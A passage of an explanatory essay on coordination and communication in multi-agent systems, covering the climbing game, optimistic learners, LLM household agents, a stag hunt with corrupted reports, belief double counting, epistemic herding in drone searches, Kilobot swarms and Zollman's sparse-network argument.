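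Comparing the two readings would not help either. Readings that agree are right 84 per cent of the time, but the drones can only guess when the readings disagree, so overall success is again 70 per cent. Which sensor arrangement works better also depends on the task. If one drone were enough to rescue the hiker, drones with separate sensors would succeed on 91 per cent of missions, compared with 70 per cent for drones sharing one sensor.

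Drone 2 has to learn drone 1's reading somehow, for example by radio. If a fault or an attacker reverses the message with probability q, drone 1 still follows its own sensor but drone 2 goes the other way, so

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.7\,(1-q)$$

When q is 0.1, the team succeeds 63 per cent of the time. Success falls to 50 per cent when q is about 0.29, and above that the drones would do better to agree on north before take-off and ignore the radio. This assumes that drone 2 treats every message as correct. If it knew that the link reversed every message, it could go to the opposite site and success would return to 70 per cent.

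### A trap for agents that learn separately

In that example, a designer picks the rule. Agents that learn by trial and error have to find one themselves and can get stuck on a poor one. The standard illustration is the Climb Game from the comparison of critics. Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced it as the climbing game in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. The full table shows what both agents receive when each picks A, B or C at the same time.

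| | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 1 picks B | Agent 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 picks A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 picks B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 picks C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While each agent's partner still chooses at random, the penalties make B as unattractive as A. Only C has a positive average reward, 3.7 for agent 1 and 1.7 for agent 2, so both agents come to prefer it and receive 5. While agent 1 keeps choosing C, agent 2 discovers that B yields 6. Agent 1 then discovers that B yields 7 against B, and they stay there. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment followed this path. Lyu and colleagues' learners, which adjusted the probabilities of their actions directly, stopped at the pair of actions worth 5, while a central controller always found the pair worth 11.

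Neither agent can raise the pair's payoff from 7 to 11 by itself, because the first to switch to A lowers it by 37 points. Occasional experiments by the partner don't help much. If agent 2 mixes A and B, A becomes agent 1's best choice only once agent 2 picks it more than 77 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, the threshold is 73 per cent.

Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that saw each other's actions after every round and kept a separate value for each pair of actions. These agents can learn that choosing A together gives a reward of 11. But they performed much like independent learners, which don't record what their partners did, because they still judged each action by what the partner usually did. They lack a way to switch to A at the same time. A message such as "A next round" would be enough if the partner believed it, and so would an agreement made before the game.

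Larger teams can also fail to coordinate, including some that share data during training. *CURO* (2022) describes a hunt with eight predators and eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid, where each predator sees a 5-by-5 patch. The team receives a reward of 10 for a successful capture and a penalty of 2 when a predator tries to capture prey alone. QMIX, a popular method that trains agents centrally, never learned a policy with a positive reward. QPLEX, which can represent a wider range of team values, also failed. Two other centrally trained methods solved the task, one of them by adding a curriculum to QMIX. Access to the team's data was therefore not enough, and success depended on how training handled the penalty.

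### Optimism and where it fails

Agents can remedy this by being optimistic about each other and giving bad results less weight, as in hysteretic Q-learning. In distributed Q-learning, the most optimistic version, an agent raises its estimate of an action after a better result and never lowers it. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates become 11 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so it picks A, and agent 2 does the same. Lenient learners ignore most bad results at first and fewer as they gain experience.

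Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, measured how often such methods end at the best pair. They ran 500 trials per entry and tuned each algorithm for its best result.

| Method | Fixed rewards | Partly random rewards | Fully random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
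| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Random rewards can mislead optimistic agents. Suppose that when both agents choose B, they receive 14 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the average is still 7. An agent that remembers only its best result now values B at 14 and prefers it to A, which never yields more than 11. Recursive FMQ handles this better because it tracks how often an action's best result recurs and relies more on the average when that result is rare. But it was designed for one-shot games like this one, not for tasks with many steps.

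Lucky rewards mislead agents that stay lenient, but agents that start averaging their results fall back into the original trap. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this dilemma and proposes keeping a range of plausible results for each kind of action and discarding punishing results that probably came from failed coordination.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied optimism to a newer algorithm in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*. They changed a version of PPO so that a worse-than-usual result no longer makes an action less likely. The method found the best pair in simple games like this one. It also beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. Optimism did little for deep Q-learning, which already tends to overestimate values. The researchers left random rewards to future work, and their agents saw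 the full state of the environment. The results therefore don't show how the method would perform with gusts of wind or a narrow camera view.

An optimistic agent also has to succeed once before it can remember a success. Two agents with three actions each, choosing at random, will hit the best pair once in nine tries on average. For ten agents with five actions each, the chance of hitting the best combination is about one in ten million per try.

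### Conventions, watching and traces

Agents can avoid failures of coordination, often without communicating, if they have something else in common to act on. The simplest is a convention, a rule that every agent already follows, such as "always go north" or "drone 1 takes the north-east quarter". A designer can program the convention in advance, or the agents can develop one themselves. Claus and Boutilier had two independent learners play a game that paid 10 whenever their choices matched and nothing otherwise. The learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two matching choices in about half the trials. Chance gave one option a slight lead, and each agent's growing preference for it then reinforced the other's.

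Learned conventions become less reliable when mistakes are heavily penalized. In a second game, agents scored 10 for either of two good matches, 2 for a safe match, and a penalty for mixing up the two good ones. The larger the penalty, the more often the agents settled for the safe match. Loaded conventions don't have this problem, but they can't respond to anything that happens later. If drone 1 crashes on its way to the north-east quarter, the other drones keep to their own quarters and nobody searches that one.

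Agents can coordinate by watching their teammates. A drone's view of a teammate is local information, but it can reveal what the teammate knows. In the stretcher example, drone 2 can wait until drone 1 sets off and then follow it. The team succeeds 70 per cent of the time, as it would with a perfect radio, but with a short delay. If drone 2 misjudges the direction with probability q, the formula for the faulty radio applies unchanged. Watching has one advantage over messages, because a hostile drone can radio different lies to two teammates but can't fly in two directions at once. However, a drone that sees only the 5-by-5 patch of cells around it will rarely see a teammate.

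Agents can also read traces, the changes that teammates leave in the environment. A household robot that sees a cleared table can infer that somebody has already taken the plates, even if that person has left the room. Traces persist and require no radio. But agents usually can't tell from a trace who made it or what that agent will do next, and some jobs leave no trace. A drone that inspects a cell and finds nothing leaves the cell unchanged, so traces are hard to use in a search.

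### Seeing a partner or sharing what it knows

Most experiments give agents several of these sources at once. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, October 2026) tested them separately. Two agents, a robot and a simulated human running on the same language model, carried out 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. Both knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects, and they never exchanged plans or task messages.

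In the baseline, each agent saw only nearby objects, including whether anyone was holding them, so it had to infer its partner's work from traces left behind. The researchers then tested every combination of three additions. The first let an agent see what its partner was doing, and the second let the two merge their records of where objects were, both only while the agents were in the same room. The third was an instruction to each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

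The table shows results without prediction for the strongest and weakest of the four models. Wasted effort is the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily.

| | DeepSeek V3.2: success | Steps | Wasted effort | Llama 3.1 8B: success | Steps | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 82.3% | 3,857 | 38.2% | 60.9% | 4,214 | 62.3% |
| Sees partner | 83.6% | 3,112 | 28.1% | 58.8% | 4,022 | 58.5% |
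| Shares object records | 82.2% | 2,951 | 34.8% | 54.3% | 4,914 | 69.6% |
| Both | 82.4% | 2,794 | 27.5% | 62.3% | 3,781 | 58.5% |

For the strong model, neither sharing records nor seeing the partner made much difference to whether the pair finished the task. Each configuration ran only once, with a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so the differences in the model's success rate could easily be chance. The gains in efficiency were clearer, with shared records shortening the work by 23 per cent and sight of the partner cutting wasted effort by about a quarter. Once the agents had one of the two, adding the other saved little more time.

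The weak model did worst when it shared records without seeing its partner. The shared records had no labels showing where each entry came from, so an agent might find that a cup had moved without knowing whether its partner had moved it. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't connect such changes to its partner's work, although they didn't test this directly. If they are right, attaching the sender's name to each shared observation would be an easy improvement.

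When the two Llama models had a complete and current map of every object, the work took 43 per cent less time than in the baseline, but 86 to 94 per cent of the wasted effort remained. Most of the duplicated work therefore came from not knowing what the partner was doing, which a map of the objects doesn't show.

Predicting the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and information, by between 2.1 and 7.1 points. The agents appear to have acted on their predictions, for example leaving a job undone because they expected the partner to do it. Even with the complete map, the Llama models got the type of the partner's next action wrong more than half the time.

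Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about coordination without sharing. An agent that could see its partner also received whatever the partner was looking at, so the benefit of "watching" comes partly from shared information. Agents can also recover from poor coordination in household tasks. If both go to fetch the same plate, they lose time but can still finish, whereas two drones that each carry half a stretcher to a different site have failed.

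### When sharing adds nothing, and when it is essential

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams of agents that must perform at any level of communication, from none to complete, without knowing the level in advance. They call this hybrid execution. They found that several standard tasks were unsuitable for testing it, because agents that saw everyone's observations did no better than agents that saw only their own.

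In one task, agents spread out to cover landmarks, and scores closer to zero are better. Independent Q-learners scored −393.9 with their own observations and −384.8 with every agent's. Independent PPO agents did better with their own observations (−400.9) than with every agent's (−404.8). Each agent could already see all the landmarks and the other agents, so sharing observations gave it no new information.

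In another task, agents searched a 15-by-15 grid for food, and each saw only part of it. Sharing information still made little difference, because agents recorded positions relative to themselves. "Food two cells to my left" is of little use to a teammate that doesn't know where the sender is. This result therefore isn't evidence that the team could manage without communication, unlike the result of the earlier task, where sharing didn't help because the agents already had the information.

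The researchers then built tasks in which no agent had enough information on its own. In HearSee, the goal is for two agents to reach a landmark. One agent observes the landmark's position but not its own, while the other observes both agents' positions but not the landmark's.

| Learning method | Own observations only | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | −114.5 | −24.5 |
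| QMIX | −62.2 | −23.6 |
| Independent PPO | −114.1 | −25.7 |
| PPO with a centralised critic | −70.5 | −25.7 |

Central training helped here even without messages, but it closed only about half the gap. These averages come from three training runs per setting. Some of the scores without sharing varied widely, but that variation is far too small to explain the gaps.

Santos and colleagues also developed MARO, a method that lets agents work with fewer messages. Each agent runs a model that predicts its teammates' missing observations and uses the predictions until a real message arrives. When the researchers set the reliability of the links at random, Q-learners with MARO scored −29.6 in HearSee, close to the −24.5 with perfect links. Agents that replaced missing observations with zeros scored −64.0. MARO equalled or beat every alternative in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and learning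 method.

Prediction worked here and failed in the household experiment, probably because MARO's model had trained on the movements of the very agents it had to predict, while the language models had no such training. However, all the agents exchanged their full observations at the first step, even in runs where every later message failed. The landmark doesn't move, so the second agent knew its location for the rest of the run. The experiment therefore shows that a team can sometimes replace repeated messages with one early exchange and a model of what follows, but not that it can coordinate without any communication. In some settings, MARO's scores also fell at the lowest levels of communication until the researchers included dropped messages in training.

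These results suggest that designers can test whether agents need to share observations before adding a communication channel. They can train the team once with each agent seeing everyone's observations and once with each seeing only its own. If the scores are similar, messages about the environment are unlikely to be worth their risks, at least on that task. Designers should also check whether the agents can use what they receive, since similar scores may only mean that the messages were badly designed.

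### Corrupted reports in a stag hunt

The stretcher example predicts that corrupted messages will ruin coordination once they are common enough. Liu, Dalton and colleagues tested something similar with seven language models in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (September 2026). Their game is the stag hunt, in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. In the main version, five copies of one model took turns to choose. Those that chose stag earned 4 each if at least three did so, and nothing otherwise. Those that chose hare always earned 2 each. Every agent saw the choices and short explanations of those before it.

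The researchers picked between one and four of the five agents as "corrupted". These agents chose honestly, but the simulator reversed their choices and wrote new explanations to match. The other agents saw the reversed choices, and the game counted them as the real moves. Nobody knew which agents were affected, or how many.

With one corrupted agent, the team succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds, whether measured by the original choices or the executed ones. With four corrupted agents, or 80 per cent of the team, the original choices would have succeeded in 78 per cent of rounds, but the executed choices succeeded in only 12 per cent.

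About three-quarters of the fall in executed success came from the simulator reversing moves rather than from changes in the agents' choices. The hunt needs at least three of the five agents to play stag. If all five choose stag, it still succeeds when the simulator reverses two of their moves but fails when it reverses three, so unanimous cooperation always fails above 40 per cent corruption. Between the lowest and highest levels of corruption, executed success fell by 85 percentage points, while success by original choices fell by 19.

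The agents chose stag more often when more of the earlier public choices had been stag, and a simple rule based on those choices matched 83 to 85 per cent of their decisions. But they adapted too little. At 80 per cent corruption, the honest agents earned an average of 1.44 per turn, less than the 2 they could have earned by always choosing hare. As with the faulty radio, beyond a certain point the agents would have done better by ignoring the team and following a fixed rule.

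The kind of corruption also mattered at first. In a smaller test with three of the models, the researchers replaced some reversed choices with random ones. First-round success was 82 per cent with random choices and 61 per cent with reversed ones, presumably because a random choice leaves an honest choice of stag unchanged half the time. By the third round the difference had disappeared.

The study's main weakness is that Liu and colleagues never ran the five-agent game without corruption, so nobody knows how often these teams would have cooperated if every report had been true. The 78 per cent figure is not a substitute, because it shows only what would have happened if the simulator had stopped reversing moves at the last moment, after false reports had already influenced many of the original choices. Most models earned the maximum in the two-agent games that ran without corruption, but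 coordinating two agents is easier than coordinating five.

The experiment also reverses both reports and moves, two faults that a real team would want to tell apart. A reversed report is like a jammed or forged radio message, while a reversed move is like someone seizing the controls. Falsifying the reports but carrying out the agents' true choices would measure the harm from misleading information alone. Removing the reports entirely would show whether the agents needed to communicate.

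## Does more communication make beliefs more accurate or only more alike?

Even true reports can mislead a team if the agents count the same evidence more than once. Suppose two drones start out thinking the hiker is equally likely to be in the north or the south. Each then collects its own evidence, which favours the north by 4 to 1. When they exchange beliefs, each multiplies the two odds and correctly gets 16 to 1.

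A minute later they exchange beliefs again, and each treats the other's message as new evidence. Now each multiplies 16 by 16 and gets 256 to 1, although neither has looked at anything in the meantime. A third exchange gives 65,536 to 1. After k exchanges the odds are

$$O_k = 4^{\,2^k}$$

The true chance that the hiker is in the south is still 1 in 17, but after two exchanges the drones act as if it were 1 in 257. They are also harder to correct. Two new readings that each favour the south by 4 to 1 would bring the proper odds of 16 to 1 against the south back to even. With the inflated odds, it would take four such readings after the second exchange and eight after the third.

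Two drones can avoid counting the same evidence twice by keeping a record of what they have already sent each other. Each divides out the part they share, so 16 times 16 divided by 16 is 16 again. In a larger team, drone 1's evidence may reach drone 3 through drone 2 and then come back to drone 1 mixed with evidence from the other drones, and drone 1 can't separate out its own part. Sending labelled readings instead of beliefs would solve the problem but use more bandwidth.

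### The cautious remedy

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed in the 1990s, is the classic way to combine estimates when nobody knows how much evidence they share. It works on estimates of quantities such as position, each with a variance that describes its uncertainty. The inverse of the variance is the precision. For independent estimates, the correct method is to add the precisions. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

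$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega) P_2^{-1}, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

P₁ and P₂ are the uncertainties of the two estimates, P is the uncertainty of the result, and ω is the weight on the first estimate. Suppose drone 1 estimates the hiker's north–south position with a variance of 1 and the east–west position with a variance of 9, while drone 2 has the reverse. Adding the precisions gives a variance of 0.9 in each direction. Averaging the precisions with equal weights gives 1.8, which is less precise but safe even if the two estimates rest partly on the same sightings. If the drones then exchange the merged estimate and combine it again, averaging leaves the variance at 1.8, whereas adding would halve the variance from 0.9 to 0.45 without any new sightings.

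This caution makes the method discard real evidence. The equivalent rule for odds would combine two independent beliefs of 4 to 1 into 4 to 1, when the drones' evidence together supports 16 to 1. Farr and colleagues also note that the method's guarantees were derived for bell-shaped uncertainty and do not carry over to a map with a probability in each cell. They used an approximate rule inspired by the method, but it had its own problems.

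### Teams that agreed and failed

Farr and colleagues ran the four-drone search of the 50-by-50 area 1,000 times in each of 108 conditions. The conditions combined four ways of communicating, three levels of message loss, three delays, and three success rules, which required two, three or all four drones to reach the target. Every drone flew towards the cell to which it currently assigned the highest probability of containing the target.

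| What each drone sent | Success, two drones required | Success, all four required | Moves taken when two succeeded | Average belief in the true cell, two required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 1.6% | 121 | 30% |
| Its best guess, every move | 38.8% | 38.5% | 82 | 35% |
| Its five likeliest cells, every move | 63.9% | 61.1% | 86 | 63% |
| Its five likeliest cells, only after a marked change in uncertainty | 73.4% | 69.8% | 94 | 70% |

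Communication made beliefs more accurate on average, and it was necessary when all four drones had to arrive. But sending best guesses was no better than not communicating when only two had to arrive.

Sharing also changed how beliefs were distributed, which the averages don't show. When all four drones were required, silent teams hardly ever succeeded, yet their members gave the true cell an average probability of 34 per cent. Typically one or two drones had found the target and couldn't tell the rest. With constant sharing the average was 65 per cent, but it varied between searches almost as much as is mathematically possible, so in nearly every search either the whole team knew where the target was or nobody did.

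Farr and colleagues call it malignant epistemic herding when a team fails while its members' beliefs are nearly the same. When two drones were required, they report herding rates of 99.0 per cent for constant sharing of five cells and 6.2 per cent for sharing only after a marked change. These must be shares of the failed searches, since 63.9 per cent of the searches with constant sharing succeeded. As shares of all searches, the rates were about 36 and 1.6 per cent.

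Herding fell by about 34 percentage points, but failures fell by only 9.5, from 36.1 to 26.6 per cent. So most of the reduction in herding came from teams that still failed to find the hiker but whose members disagreed. That is arguably a better way to fail, because a divided team is still searching in several places and an operator can see that something is unresolved.

### Where the false confidence came from

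Farr and colleagues explain herding as a feedback loop. When one drone becomes confident about a wrong cell, its teammates give its message extra weight because of that confidence. They become more confident too, and their messages then reinforce the belief.

This leaves open how the first drone became confident. The simulated sensors were perfect, so no drone ever saw a false sign of the target. A drone could rule cells out, but it could not collect evidence for one particular empty cell. The initial preference must have come from the small random differences that the researchers put into the starting beliefs to prevent ties, and the rule for combining messages did the rest:

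$$b'(c) \propto b(c) + \sum_{j} w_j\, m_j(c)$$

b(c) is the drone's own probability for cell c, mⱼ(c) is the probability in teammate j's message, and the weights wⱼ add up to one, with more weight for confident senders. A message adds nothing to the cells it leaves out. If all four drones list the same five cells, each of those cells doubles its probability relative to the others at every exchange. Starting from an even map, twelve exchanges would raise the five cells' combined probability from 0.2 per cent to 89 per cent without a single observation. This is only a sketch of the mechanism, since the drones' own observations would interfere in a real run, but the error is the same as in the jump from 16 to 256.

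The messages also left out where each drone had already looked, which is the most useful information a searching drone has. Nobody tested a team that shared lists of empty cells, each counted once. The experiment is therefore good evidence against repeating beliefs but only weak evidence against communication in general. The flight rule made the results worse because drones that agreed on a cell all flew to it. A planner that kept them apart would probably have reduced this effect.

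### Sending only when something has changed

The best-performing teams used what engineers call event-triggered communication, in which an agent sends a message only when some quantity has moved far enough since its last one. Farr and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is:

$$H = -\sum_c b(c)\,\log b(c), \qquad \text{send if } |H_{\text{now}} - H_{\text{last sent}}| \ge 0.20$$

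For a drone whose belief is spread evenly over the cells it hasn't ruled out, a drop of 0.20 means eliminating about 18 per cent of them. At the start that is roughly 450 cells, or 90 moves in a straight line. A drone that sees the target crosses the threshold at once, and its message is weighted heavily because its entropy is now low.

A separate set of runs varied the threshold. These results are for a threshold of two drones, and herding is measured here as a share of all searches.

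| Threshold | Messages per search | Success | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always send) | 1,553 | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 48 | 64.1% | 23.4% |
| 0.10 | 29 | 67.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 70.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.35 | 18 | 78.1% | 2.3% |

The lowest threshold above zero removed 97 per cent of the messages and barely changed the success rate. Most of the benefit came from removing about thirty more messages. Random losses had less effect than one might expect. When all four drones were required and the network dropped about three-quarters of the messages, teams that constantly shared five cells succeeded in 59.4 per cent of searches, compared with 61.6 per cent when every message arrived. Teams that sent best guesses did better when a third of their messages were lost, succeeding in 40.8 per cent of searches instead of 33.6 per cent.

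The timing of messages may matter more than their number, but Farr and colleagues did not test a team that sent twenty messages at fixed intervals, so their results can't separate the two effects.

The entropy rule has two faults that this task could not reveal. A drone's entropy also changes when it absorbs a teammate's message, so repeated information can trigger another message just as a new observation can. And a drone that switches in one step from 90 per cent sure of one cell to 90 per cent sure of another has the same entropy as before, so it sends nothing. This hardly matters when the target stays still, but when the target moves, the rule would suppress the message the team needs. A rule that measured how much the belief itself had changed, and counted only changes from the drone's own sensors, would avoid both faults.

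### Robots stuck on an outdated choice

Herding also happens among agents that never combine probabilities. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied swarms of up to 50 Kilobots, robots about three centimetres wide, that had to agree on the best of several sites in a one-metre square. The sites were simulated on a control computer, which sent the robots virtual sensor readings by infrared, so the researchers could add sites, remove them or change their quality.

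Each robot remembered one site and its own rough estimate of that site's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then repeated a few simple steps:

- As it wandered, it measured any site it came across. If a new site seemed clearly better than its own, it switched with a probability equal to the new site's quality.
- Every half-second, it voted for its site with a probability equal to the estimated quality, so robots at good sites voted more often.
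- Every two seconds, it read one vote from the robots in range. If the vote was for a different site, the robot gave up its own choice and travelled to the other site to measure it. It did not vote again until it got there.

The votes contained a location but no quality estimate, so one robot's measurement error could not spread. In the main test, all 50 robots had settled on a blue site of quality 0.6 when a red site of quality 0.8 appeared.

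When every robot can hear every other, a new opinion loses supporters faster than it gains them. The first robot to discover the red site will next read a vote for blue, because all 49 others favour blue, and it abandons its discovery within seconds. Its own votes make up only about one in 37 of those that each other robot receives. It may still win a recruit or two, but at one centimetre per second a recruit can need a minute or more to reach the red site, and the votes for blue that it reads on the way redirect it.

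When robots can communicate over only 10 centimetres, each has one or two others in range on average, and often none. A robot that discovers the better site can therefore keep its opinion long enough to meet supporters of blue one or two at a time. It votes more often than they do because its site is better, so the quality of a site has more influence than the number of robots supporting it.

The short-range swarm switched to the red site in all 100 simulations and in all six runs with real robots. A run counted as successful if, on average, more than 80 per cent of the swarm favoured red during the last ten minutes. Swarms with global communication did not switch reliably in either setting. In a simpler simulation, where a site of quality 0.8 competed with an established one of 0.7, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots never switched. Packing more robots into the same space had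 a similar effect to extending their range, because both gave each robot more neighbours.

Each condition had only six physical runs, but the simulations showed the same pattern, and the researchers' equations predict it. The global condition was partly artificial because an overhead camera system counted the supporters of each site, and each robot drew a random vote from those counts. This should reproduce the logic of global communication, but not the message collisions and delays of a real shared channel.

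The University of Sheffield's press announcement, *Less chat can help robots make better decisions*, states that the study disproves the theory that more connections always make information exchange more effective. More connections did sometimes help. Talamali and colleagues found that a very short communication range slowed the swarm down, so the best range was intermediate. News also travelled faster through well-connected swarms on the rare occasions when it survived.

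The experiments also included robots that did not communicate. With perfect sensors, these robots switched every time and faster than any others. With realistic sensor noise, they could not agree on the best site, while swarms that communicated over short distances could. Communication helped here because it averaged out individual errors, and only a few neighbours were needed for that.

### When the robots' disadvantage disappears

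Later work has narrowed the finding. *The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring* (Aust, Talamali and colleagues, 2022) moved the problem to a simulated floor of blue and yellow tiles. Fifty robots began with the outdated belief that most tiles were blue and had to discover that most were yellow. In the earlier study, the time a newly converted robot spent measuring before it voted at full strength had depended on travel time. The simulation let the researchers control it directly.

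When new converts needed a minute before they could recruit others, a long communication range again made the swarm less likely to correct itself. This disadvantage gradually vanished as the delay shortened, because converts could then recruit others before the majority won them back. Having many connections therefore hurts when converts are slow to recruit, and a designer who can shorten the delay may not need to reduce the range.

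When estimates were noisy and robots had few neighbours, the swarm adapted only if the robots spent a long time on their measurements. Aust and colleagues could not explain this mathematically because their equations leave out noise. They ran 30 simulations per condition and did not test physical robots.

The content of the messages matters too. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar task in which robots sent one another raw samples, each "black" or "white". Every robot counted all the samples it had taken or received. It also kept a running total of how far recent samples departed from its estimate, and reset its count when that total became too large. Halfway through each 20-minute run, the researchers reversed the proportions of black and white.

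More communication helped here. When the share of white tiles went from 70 to 30 per cent, five robots that could all hear one another detected the change after 20 seconds on average. Eight robots with a range of three body lengths took 62 seconds, even though there were more of them. When the change was small, from 55 to 45 per cent, the fully connected robots detected 88 per cent of changes and the short-range robots 78 per cent. A larger share of the fully connected robots' alarms were also genuine.

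In a rival method, robots also reset their beliefs when enough neighbours did so, and could adopt their neighbours' decisions. For the large change, 97 per cent of this method's alarms were genuine at short range, but only 20 per cent with full communication. A false alarm in one robot could presumably set off others. An older method that also used neighbours' decisions raised fewer false alarms when everyone could communicate, so copying doesn't always have this effect. Still, the robots that did best with full communication shared what they had sensed and drew their own conclusions.

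### Zollman's case for sparse networks

Double counting and slow recruits are faults in how agents handle messages. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that communication can hurt even agents that share raw results and update on them correctly. In Zollman's basic model of a scientific community, doctors choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. They treat patients, see their own results and those of connected colleagues, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

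The argument has five steps:

1. Agents learn about the new option only while somebody is using it.
2. Each agent uses whichever option currently looks better, and never tries the other just to learn about it.
3. Early results can make the better option look worse by chance.
4. If everyone sees the same results, an unlucky run can persuade everyone to give up the better option at once. No new evidence about it then appears, so the mistake is permanent.
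5. If each agent sees only a few others' results, an unlucky run discourages only some of them. The rest carry on, and their later results can win the others back.

Zollman concluded that a sparsely connected group is more likely to end up with the right answer, although it takes longer to get there.

A calculation illustrates the fourth step. Four agents each try a new option ten times. It succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and they abandon it if fewer than half of the trials they know about succeed. An agent that sees only its own trials gives up 17 per cent of the time. If the four pool their 40 trials, the chance falls to 7 per cent, so pooling makes each agent's belief more accurate. But when the pooled result is misleading, all four give up together, whereas four isolated agents would all give up less than 0.1 per cent of the time. An isolated agent that gives up, however, never learns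 of its mistake. This favours groups with a few links, through which agents still trying the option can share their results with those that gave up.

*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016 preprint; final version 2017) reran models of this kind with a wider range of settings. It found that sparse networks had an advantage only in a narrow range where learning is hard, because the options are nearly equal, each agent gathers little data per round, or the group is small. Outside that range, well-connected groups were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner. The preprint calls reducing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities.

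By the same arithmetic, if each of the four agents has 100 trials instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results mislead them falls from 7 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent, which leaves almost no risk for a sparse network to reduce.

Rosenstock and colleagues' criticism of the policy advice is convincing, since nobody running a real group knows in advance whether its problem falls in the narrow range. But it doesn't refute the mechanism, which they reproduce under the right conditions. Robots that must choose between two nearly equal search methods after a handful of flights could meet those conditions.

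The second step of Zollman's argument is the easiest to change. It also explains why the result seems to contradict the √N gain from pooling in bandit problems. Good bandit algorithms keep trying options that might still be best, so a shared run of bad luck doesn't end the experiment. A designer can program robots to do the same, or assign one to keep testing the unpopular option while they all share their results. Human scientists are harder to instruct, which may be why Zollman focused on the network instead. Zollman also found that stubborn initial beliefs could preserve variety in much the same way.

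*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) reports that when agents prefer, other things being equal, to act as their neighbours do, accurate agreement is generally less likely and the group can stay permanently split. Such agents may continue with an inferior option after the evidence has turned against it, and their choices then produce no data about the better one.

### When less communication helps

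Good evidence supports sending fewer messages when agents exchange beliefs and can't tell which parts they have already counted. The agents should then send messages only after a real change or, if bandwidth allows, send labelled observations instead, which keeps the whole benefit of pooling.

In a changing environment, the case for a short communication range applies mainly to agents that follow the votes of others and take time to confirm what they hear. Their majority opinion reflects past conditions, and each extra link makes it more likely to override a new discovery. Agents that share first-hand samples have less of this problem, and in Siemensma and colleagues' simulations they noticed changes sooner when fully connected.

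Misleading early evidence is the weakest reason to remove communication links between agents. It does harm only when the problem is hard and the agents stop exploring, so keeping them exploring is a more direct fix. If that isn't possible, a sparse network may be worth its slower progress, provided the team has time.

Time can change the answer in the other cases as well. Farr and colleagues repeated their search on grids of different sizes, with three drones required. On a 25-by-25 grid with only 50 moves, selective sending had no real advantage over constant sharing, with success rates of 67.7 and 67.2 per cent. On a 100-by-100 grid with 500 moves, selective sending succeeded in 58.2 per cent of searches, constant sharing in 45.1 per cent, and silent teams in only 2.6 per cent. A large search gives a team more ways to agree on the wrong place, but it also gives a drone that kept its own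 opinion more time to find the right one.

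## How much harm can corrupted shared information do?

Suppose ten agents each estimate the same quantity, such as the wind speed over a search area, from 100 readings with a standard deviation of 1. An agent working alone has a typical error of 1/√100, or 0.10. If the agents average all 1,000 readings, the typical error falls to 0.032. Now one agent adds an amount b to its report. This shifts the average by b/10, and the typical error becomes

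$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1000} + \left(\frac{b}{10}\right)^2}$$

When b is 0.1, about the size of an honest agent's own error, E rises only to 0.033. When b is about 0.95, E reaches 0.10, and the pooled estimate is no better than a lone agent's. When b is 3, the pooled estimate's error is three times a lone agent's, and with a plain average it keeps growing without limit as b increases.

A report that is off by 0.95 stands out, though, because honest reports are usually off by about a tenth as much. A lie of 0.3 is harder to tell from an honest error, but it raises the pooled error only to 0.044, less than half that of an agent learning alone. Robust aggregation relies on the most harmful lies being easier to notice.

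With N agents, n readings each and a standard deviation of σ, pooling becomes worse than working alone when b exceeds

$$b^{*} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{N(N-1)}{n}}$$

More readings per agent lower this threshold, from 0.95 with 100 readings to 0.095 with 10,000, because agents that can already learn accurately alone have little to gain from each other. More agents raise it, to about 10 for a team of 100, but only if there is still just one liar. If ten of the 100 agents lie in the same direction, the threshold falls back to about 1. A larger team therefore protects well against one liar but hardly at all against a constant proportion of liars.

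So far the comparison covers only what honest agents lose. It changes if the false report comes from a faulty sensor whose owner believes it. When the agents work alone, the owner is off by b and the other nine are unaffected. When they pool, all ten are off by b/10. The errors from the fault add up to b either way, but pooling turns one large error into ten small ones, which may or may not be an improvement depending on the task.

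### Does sharing multiply a fixed amount of corruption?

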